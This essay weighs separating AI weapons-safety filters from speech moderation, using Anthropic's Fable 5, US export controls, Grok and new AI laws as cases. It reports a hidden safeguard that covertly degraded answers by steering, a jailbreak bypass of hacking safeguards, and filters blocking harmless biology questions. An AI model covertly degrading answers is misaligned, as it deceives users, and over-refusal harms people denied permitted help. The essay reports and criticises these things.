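Anthropic's method takes longer. If someone at the company added a ban on criticising the president to the biology constitution, the filter already in service would not change until the company had generated new examples, retrained the classifier and tested it. That isn't much of an obstacle, since Anthropic put a rewritten biology filter into service within two months of Fable 5's launch. But more employees would have to take part, and any of them could object or talk to a reporter.

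The claim is also weaker because policies are easy to swap. A government that wants to block opinions doesn't have to wait for someone to build a weapons filter it can take over. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard includes a category for politically sensitive topics. The hard part of building a weapons filter is getting the expertise about weapons, which doesn't help to block opinions.

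A censor could reuse everything around the classifier: the software that sends every message through a check, the logs, and the staff who act on flags. Most large AI companies would have these anyway, because they moderate hate speech and investigate fraud, so adding a weapons filter barely increases S for them. The claim may be stronger against a company whose filters cover little besides severe harms, as xAI's seem to, because the weapons filter may be the main reason the surrounding system was built.

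Filters in use have widened in scope, though the examples so far are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists new classifiers that also cover distillation and frontier AI development, which are much closer to the company's commercial interests than weapons are, but it lists none that cover opinions.

Llama Guard's category for mass-casualty weapons is a clearer case. Between versions 2 and 4, it grew to cover endorsing the creation of these weapons as well as helping to create them, in what looks like careless drafting.

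A rule that blocked only help with making weapons would be easier to police. An opinion gives no such help, so blocking an essay for its opinions would plainly be an error, and its author could point that out.

### Secret decisions about who may know what

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted its controversial passage. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards for requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips, "will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer these requests, but less well.

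Anthropic named three methods. It could modify the prompt before the model read it. It could use a small set of extra weights, trained to change the model's behaviour. Or it could use a steering vector, which shifts the model's activations while it writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activations at some point in the model, v is a direction associated with a kind of behaviour, and α is the strength of the push along v. If v pointed towards vaguer answers, a larger α would make the answer vaguer. The user would see fluent text and no sign that Anthropic had interfered.

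The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in a million, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But it damages trust among many more users, because anyone who gets a poor answer about chip design now has to wonder whether it was deliberate. Hiding the safeguard also hides its mistakes. If 60 of those 300 requests were students' homework, the students would get worse answers and have no reason to complain, so Anthropic would never hear from them.

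Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that conflicts with its maker's goals. The research firm SemiAnalysis and others called it "secret sabotage", according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). The headline of Dent (2026), *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, uses a version of the phrase.

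Many of the critics did not object to filters as such. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the visible filters for hacking and biology as sensitive and frustrating, but says Anthropic was "definitely within its power" to impose them. It treats the hidden filter as the damaging one. The blogger Zvi took a similar view in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using Fable to build frontier models, even if the motive was partly competitive, but that hiding the restriction was a serious mistake.

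Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within 48 hours. In a statement that Zvi reproduces, it promised that users would see the switch to Opus 4.8 "every time it happens" and that developers who reach the model through their own software would get a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic also explained in the statement why it had hidden the safeguard. It had wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, and a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand probing. Someone who sees a fallback notice knows that the filter caught the request, and can reword it until the notice stops appearing. A hidden safeguard gives no such signal, and Anthropic said it could target one more narrowly. That is an advantage because a narrower filter interferes with fewer harmless requests, but users have to trust the company about mistakes they can't see.

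Anthropic then rewrote the system card. Its changelog of 11 June records that the card now describes a fallback to an Opus model, and that the company kept its discussion of the first version's implications for the model's welfare. Anthropic now tells the critics when it restricts them, but it can still restrict them, and the safeguard's purpose is the same. The company still says it worries about speeding up developers who might build equally risky systems without equal safeguards, though it admits it is unsure how severe that risk is.

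"Secret" is also only partly accurate. Anthropic hid the safeguard in each conversation but disclosed it in a public document, where the critics learned of it. A company that wanted to deceive everyone would have left that passage out. Nobody can rule out that another company has a similar safeguard it hasn't disclosed.

The usual reply to this claim is that a company's refusal differs from a state ban. A state can fine or imprison people who publish what it has banned, while a company can only decline to write something, and the customer can go elsewhere, as the molecular biologist who asked about soap did. US law gives companies some protection for such choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about which posts to show as expression covered by the First Amendment. Whether the same applies to a chatbot's answers is unsettled.

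This reply assumes that users can go elsewhere. A vaccine researcher who needs the best available model may have two or three companies to choose from, all with similar filters. Andreessen's "control layer" argument is strongest when there are so few alternatives. If people come to use AI for their schooling, medical care and dealings with government, a refusal by the few leading companies could keep them from knowing something almost as effectively as a law. If an official has pressured those companies, there is little difference between a refusal and a ban.

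In 2018 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and other civil-liberties groups published the Santa Clara Principles. The groups accepted that social media companies would remove some posts, and set conditions for doing it fairly. A company should publish how much it removes, tell each affected user what it removed and why, and offer an appeal to a human being. Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5 met only part of the first condition, with its estimate of 0.03%. The visible fallback adds the notice to users. A chip designer who thinks the classifier made a mistake also needs a person to review the request, which switching to Opus doesn't provide.

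## Would separating the two weaken the charge?

Separating the filters would probably satisfy some people who object only to rules on hate speech and misinformation. It would do little to satisfy anyone who objects to a company deciding which biology questions its customers may ask. The clearest evidence is that in June 2026 conservative critics described Anthropic's biology and hacking filters as censorship, although the company doesn't list hate speech among the subjects those filters cover.

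### The case for separating

People who work on catastrophic risks have worried about the word "safety" since the early image generators. Suppose a company blocks a request for a harmless picture and tells the user that this is for safety. The user can see that the model could have made it, and the next prompt may produce something much uglier without warning, so the block seems to be just for show. If the company calls it AI safety, the user concludes that AI safety means treating adults like children, and is less likely to listen when somebody uses the same words about a nerve agent.

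Many conservatives, libertarians and centrists already think big technology companies moderate speech with a left-wing bias. Most of them presumably don't want AI to help a stranger start a plague. But if they think safety researchers are building tools for partisan censorship, they may oppose the whole field, including the parts they would otherwise support. Filters also annoy people on the left when they block sex education or gay subjects.

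The proposed remedy mostly changes vocabulary. A company would admit when a filter protects it from lawsuits, call its hate-speech rules "moderation", and reserve "safety" for severe harm. This would take almost no effort compared with splitting the weights, the pipeline or the team. The evidence that it would work is weak. It consists largely of hostile social media posts, and researchers who study bias were arguing with researchers who fear catastrophe long before chatbots had filters.

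Supporters of separation also tend to prefer unobtrusive methods, such as leaving unwanted material out of the training data, because an open refusal feels more oppressive. Anthropic's attempt to weaken Fable's answers about AI development in secret shows the limits of that advice. The secrecy angered people more than an open refusal probably would have. (Leaving material out of the training data is less deceptive than giving a customer a deliberately worse answer, so the comparison is imperfect.)

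### The case against

Some critics object to gatekeeping itself, so narrowing a filter would not satisfy them. After Anthropic agreed to make its safeguard on AI development visible, Willison (2026) welcomed the change in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* but said the company should drop the whole category of refusals.

Outsiders also can't easily tell which filter stopped a message, or whether a filter did, because the user often sees the same polite refusal. A company could split every layer of its system without any customer noticing. The split could change the minds only of critics who object solely to speech rules, and only if they hear about it and believe it. If, to use invented figures, 40% of critics object solely to speech rules and 25% of those hear about the split and believe it, at most 10% of all critics would change their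 minds.

For people who study bias, the most important objection is that separation would make protection from hate a lower priority. Money and senior staff tend to go to whatever an organisation calls safety. If hate speech no longer counts as safety, people who receive threats today may lose protection so that efforts against a future attack become more popular. But a hate-speech team with its own budget might do better than one that always has to compete with work on bioweapons for attention.

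Most of the real cases involve narrowing rather than separation, because the government or company stopped working on speech or had done little work on it to begin with. Anthropic's Fable classifiers come closest to separation, since the company still has rules on hate speech but enforces them by other means.

### Britain renames its institute

When Rishi Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 his successors renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would drop bias and free speech to concentrate on crime and national security, according to The Independent's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of Parliament's science committee that the new name better reflected work on chemical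 and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute tests AI models and doesn't filter anybody's messages, so the government separated only areas of research.

Several groups that care about bias immediately objected. LBC reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the work of the renamed AI Safety Institute. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change disappointing, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* (2025). The AI Now Institute, an American group critical of the large AI companies, was more worried about the government institute's new partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory, because frontier models have security weaknesses.

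The narrower agenda didn't please every supporter of industry either. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), the Center for Data Innovation complained that the government was "doubling down" on narrow AI risk. The Center wanted an institute that helped people use AI, and removing speech from the list of dangers didn't address its objection to the focus on danger.

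It isn't clear how much the institute's work changed. Kyle said it "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told reporters that the focus had been on security from the start. If they were right, the government gave up very little research and mainly made a public statement about its priorities, which Full Fact and the Ada Lovelace Institute could still reasonably dislike.

There is also little sign that the statement softened American complaints about British censorship. On 14 February, the day of the announcement, US Vice President JD Vance told the Munich Security Conference that free speech was in retreat in Britain. One of his examples was a man convicted after praying silently near an abortion clinic. The institute had nothing to do with that case, so changing its name could not have answered the complaint.

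The government may have had other motives. Three days earlier, Vance had urged European governments to worry less about AI and build more of it. Fortune (2025) wrote that Kyle "struck a very similar note" when he talked about unleashing AI to grow the economy. Britain wanted American investment and goodwill, and might have changed the name even if nobody had accused the institute of censorship.

### "Woke AI" and biosecurity in Washington

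In 2025, the American government drew a distinction much like the one made by people who want separate filters. In his Paris speech, *Remarks*, Vance (2025) promised that American AI would never become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". He then distinguished between stopping a predator from reaching a child online and stopping an adult from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation. In that passage, though, he did not extend the distinction to weapons. He also began the speech by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and he warned against excessive regulation of any kind.

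President Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July. It directed the government to contract only with companies whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", as Fortune (2025) reported, and to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. The plan also gave the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including help with biological weapons, and called for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The administration therefore kept the work on weapons as part of managing AI risk but dropped the work on speech.

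Trump signed an order on "woke AI" the same day. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Companies can comply partly by disclosing documents such as their system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and test results, without handing over their weights. In December, the White House budget office told agencies to ask sellers for their acceptable-use policies and a way to report bad answers. Understanding AI's *Donald Trump just laid out his vision for AI policy* judged that the drafters had tried hard to limit the order's impact, and that much would depend on who ran the agencies.

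The order does not require a company to weaken a filter for nerve gas. But an official who checks a company's usage policy for ideology will find the rules on hate speech and weapons in the same document. A company that sells to the government therefore has a modest practical reason to publish the two sets of rules separately.

At first, people who worked on catastrophic risk didn't fare much better than those who worked on bias, although they should have if the administration objected only to speech rules. According to a July article in Fortune (2025), both groups would struggle and would recover only if something went wrong and the public pushed back.

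In the spring of 2026, Trump officials pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The bills had no obvious connection to speech, and Republican legislators in those states are unlikely to have been promoting left-wing censorship. The officials seem to have disliked state regulation whatever its subject.

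### June 2026

The administration's attitude to catastrophic risk changed when Anthropic built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By May, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) compared these agreements to the voluntary testing under President Biden that Trump's supporters had attacked.

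Then Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump issues an order on advanced AI and security |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic turns them off for everyone |
| 13 June | Trump's adviser David Sacks defends the government's action on X |
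| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon without details of the security concern. It applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check customers' nationality at login, so it shut both models down.

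The trigger was the bypass of Fable's hacking safeguards that Amazon's researchers had found and Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic said no leading company could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set by law.

Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March, gave a different account. He said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks considered a bypass serious if it let people use a cyberweapon. He also rejected any link to the administration's earlier disputes with the company.

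On the same Saturday, Sacks made a very different complaint about Fable on the podcast All-In, saying its filters stopped too much. Users had asked about mitochondria, or about a study linking weight-loss drugs to a lower risk of breast cancer, and got an answer from an older model. Sacks said big technology companies would decide who was worthy of the best AI and censor everyone else's answers, which he called "very Orwellian". MRC Free Speech America (2026), part of a conservative group that monitors the media, agreed. Its director, Michael Morris, accused Anthropic of selling "censorship in the name of safety" and compared the filters to the moderation of posts about COVID-19.

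This is the best available test of separation, and the result weakens the case for it. The classifiers covered biology, chemistry, hacking and the copying of AI models. Users saw a notice about cybersecurity and biology, with a warning that the filter might catch harmless content. MRC Free Speech America described the notice and quoted Anthropic's explanation, so it knew which filter had been triggered and why, but it still called the filter censorship.

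The most likely reason is the width of the safety margin. A question about mitochondria is no more dangerous than a school textbook, so when the filter blocks one, the stated purpose looks like an excuse to the user. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* pointed out that Anthropic had an estimated 18 to 30 million users, and that a small percentage of them could produce many complaints. If the filter wrongly stopped 1% of them, 180,000 to 300,000 people would have reason to complain. A few, such as the blogger Ben Thompson, would have large audiences.

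Sacks's two complaints are compatible, because a filter can block a student's harmless request and still let a hacker's harmful one through. A more accurate classifier would help with both problems. The government instead got a stricter one, which flags more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

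Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, then wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*). A year earlier, he had complained that officials used national security as cover for censorship, but his department had since kept the model off the market until Anthropic had a stricter filter. Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, was struck that some investors who support Trump were cheering as he shut down powerful models, which they had insisted Biden wanted to do.

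Separation may partly explain Lutnick's change. The dispute concerned a cyberweapon, not anybody's opinions, so an official who hated speech rules could support a tighter filter without embarrassment. But The Week's *AI* lists three simpler explanations: Mythos had frightened the security agencies, other countries had begun to write their own rules, and Sacks had lost his post as czar. Each could have changed the policy even if Anthropic had run its hate and weapons filters as one system.

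The way the government acted also worried people who accept that some models need controls. In *On Fable and Export Controls*, the security researchers' group AI Village supported a country's right to regulate its companies but asked for a more transparent process. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, considered Biden's proposed rules flawed and overly complex but at least predictable, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* argues that the government singled Anthropic out for a weakness that other leading models share. OpenAI did get similar treatment in late June, when it limited GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers, though at the government's request rather than under an order.

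### Why did officials call Anthropic woke?

Anthropic's blocking classifiers were also narrow in 2025, when they covered CBRN weapons. Sacks still accused the company that October of trying to bring in "Woke AI" through laws in Democratic states such as California. Two weeks earlier, California had enacted SB 53. The law, which Anthropic supported, deals with catastrophic risk and has no rules on hate speech. Sacks may have had other laws in mind, particularly those against discrimination by algorithms, but he treated the two kinds of law together.

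A month later, Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness, in which Claude answered paired requests from opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, close to Google's and xAI's models and above OpenAI's GPT-5. The test was a direct reply to the charge, but it is weak evidence of neutrality because Anthropic designed it. Even so, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in February 2026.

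That attack was about a military contract. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The disputed limits were terms of sale, and neither a hate-speech filter nor a bioweapons filter was involved.

| When | What officials objected to | Would separate filters have helped? |
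|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's support for state AI laws | No |
| February 2026 | Its refusal of some military uses | No |
| June 2026 (Sacks on All-In) | Harmless biology questions that went to an older model | No, the filter was already separate |
| June 2026 (export controls) | A bypass of the safeguards against hacking | No, the government wanted a stricter filter |

"Woke" seems to have been used mainly for a company that opposed the administration. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the settlement at the end of June as an uneasy truce, in which Anthropic promised the government early access to its models and more joint research. Officials became friendlier just as the company's filters became stricter. If the filters had caused the hostility, it should have grown.

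### Grok

xAI provides a rough comparison, because the subjects it names for its filters are mostly severe harms and don't include hate speech. In July 2025, its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a change that had brought back old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people. The failure thus began with the instructions, but a hate-speech classifier on Grok's replies might have caught many of the posts before they appeared.

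The US government remained willing to work with xAI after the posts, and within a week the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the company, alongside similar ones with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Abroad, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting the president and religious values, and a Polish minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission.

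A worse failure followed around the new year, when people used Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs on X. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation into X. The company first limited image generation to paying users, then stopped Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing.

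xAI's published list of subjects already included child sexual abuse material, so the pictures of children weren't a result of narrow filters. The filters for that material were missing, badly placed or not good enough. The pictures of adults are a fairer test of narrow filters, because sexual images of adults weren't on the list.

American conservatives did not treat all objections to these pictures as censorship. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who has often attacked technology companies over speech, called many of the pictures unacceptable and said they violated a law he had written against publishing intimate images without consent. The distinction Vance drew in Paris between predators and opinions suggests a similar boundary. So a division between "speech" and "weapons" would leave out a large group of harms that people on both sides of politics want companies to stop.

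Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, replied to the threats from London by saying that the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship". Having few filters had only moved the accusation of censorship from the company to the regulator.

xAI's easier treatment in Washington doesn't show that narrow filters win political favour. Musk spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and ran a government cost-cutting office for several months. The two men quarrelled publicly in June 2025, so he wasn't simply a friend of the White House, but few other AI companies had anything like his connections. Anthropic's boss had none of them and had refused the Pentagon's terms. Those differences could easily outweigh anything in the design of a classifier.

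### A regulator for catastrophes only

The best evidence for separation also comes from Sacks. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier models. It would resemble FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. On All-In's *Can the AI Industry Regulate Itself?* (2026), Sacks, speaking only for himself, said he could potentially support the body if it dealt only with catastrophic risks, naming cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. He ruled out disinformation and "microaggressions" and said, "this should not become a speech regulator".

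Sacks, a prominent critic, said in public that he might accept oversight of weapons if it excluded speech, but he had four other conditions. He also wanted startups and makers of open models to have a say, reviews for only the most advanced models, a voluntary trial first, and a promise that the new body would replace a government agency instead of adding to one.

He was also discussing tests that companies would face before a release, which most users never notice. Five weeks earlier, he had objected to a filter on the same subjects he now named because it interrupted customers. A person can consistently want experts to test whether a model would help with bioweapons and still resent being sent to an older model for asking about cancer. By September he was dismissive again, telling interviewers that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure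 their tech is safe*.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that three heads of leading companies similarly wanted rules for the small class of models that could create catastrophic or strategic risk. They disagreed about who should enforce the rules. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from its first day, while Hassabis preferred to start with voluntary standards.

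### What the laws cover

Legislators have already written several rules that leave most speech alone:

| Rule | What it covers | What companies have to do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Large developers publish a safety plan and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Harm on a similar scale | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident |
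| Safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI (2025) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Companies that sign assess and reduce these risks |
| EU's Digital Services Act (2022) | Illegal content, and risks to matters such as elections and public debate | Platforms handle complaints, and the largest assess and reduce the risks |

SB 53 comes closest to writing uplift into law. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a CBRN weapon but excludes information that anyone can find in much the same form outside an AI model. That exclusion would presumably cover the method for removing human DNA from a patient's sample, which Claude Opus 5.5 refused to explain. The law doesn't require companies to block any subject. It requires them to publish a plan and follow it, and a company could comply with a much smaller safety margin than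 Fable's.

New York's law was harder to pass. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's, and *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* describes the original bill as substantially gutted. The opposition came mostly from AI companies and investors. They complained about cost, liability and conflicting state rules, which a narrow definition of harm does not address.

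The European code offers better support for separation. It has three chapters, and in July 2025 xAI signed only the one on safety and security. The company said other parts would harm innovation and objected in particular to the copyright rules. If the EU had offered a single document, xAI might well have signed nothing, as Meta did. But the safety chapter covers harmful manipulation, so a critic could still find a speech rule in it.

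Rules on speech have had more trouble in court. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes for violating the First Amendment. A law about safety plans for bioweapons is less exposed to that argument, although companies can still object to being forced to publish anything. Separating the two subjects would help here regardless of anyone's goodwill, because a successful challenge to the speech rules can delay or damage the rest of a bill that covers both.

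In politics, a rule's label matters more than its content. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act for misleading blue ticks, poor advertising records and obstructing researchers. None of these findings required X to remove a post. Vance had already called the expected fine a punishment "for not engaging in censorship". He could present a dispute about blue ticks as one about opinions because the same act also covers illegal speech.

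Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, so the definition of "dangerous" would be very important. Platformer reported in May that critics of pre-release reviews feared officials would refuse to approve models that seemed "woke", or use the threat of refusal to extract favours. A definition based on deaths, dollars and weapons, like California's, would make either harder to justify. But an official could still delay a model for political reasons and give a technical excuse, since outsiders rarely see the evidence.

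### Asking the public

Sacks, Vance and the Media Research Center all have political reasons for what they say, so their reactions are a poor guide to how ordinary users would respond. A survey that asked only whether AI companies should block bioweapon recipes would also be of little use, because nearly everyone would presumably say yes, including people who were furious about the mitochondria case.

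An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could show people a chatbot refusing a request and ask whether this was censorship. The user in the example might ask for an insult, ask a harmless question about biology, or plainly request a weapon. Half the participants would see a notice that attributed the refusal to "safety", and the other half one that named the specific filter. If separation works as its supporters hope, the specific notice should make people less likely to call the weapons filter censorship.

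Researchers would need about 1,500 people for each version of the notice to reliably detect a fall from 40% to 35%, and as many again for every kind of request they wanted to examine separately. The harmless biology question would be the most informative, because if the specific notice made no difference there, a company would gain more from narrowing its safety margin than from renaming its filters.
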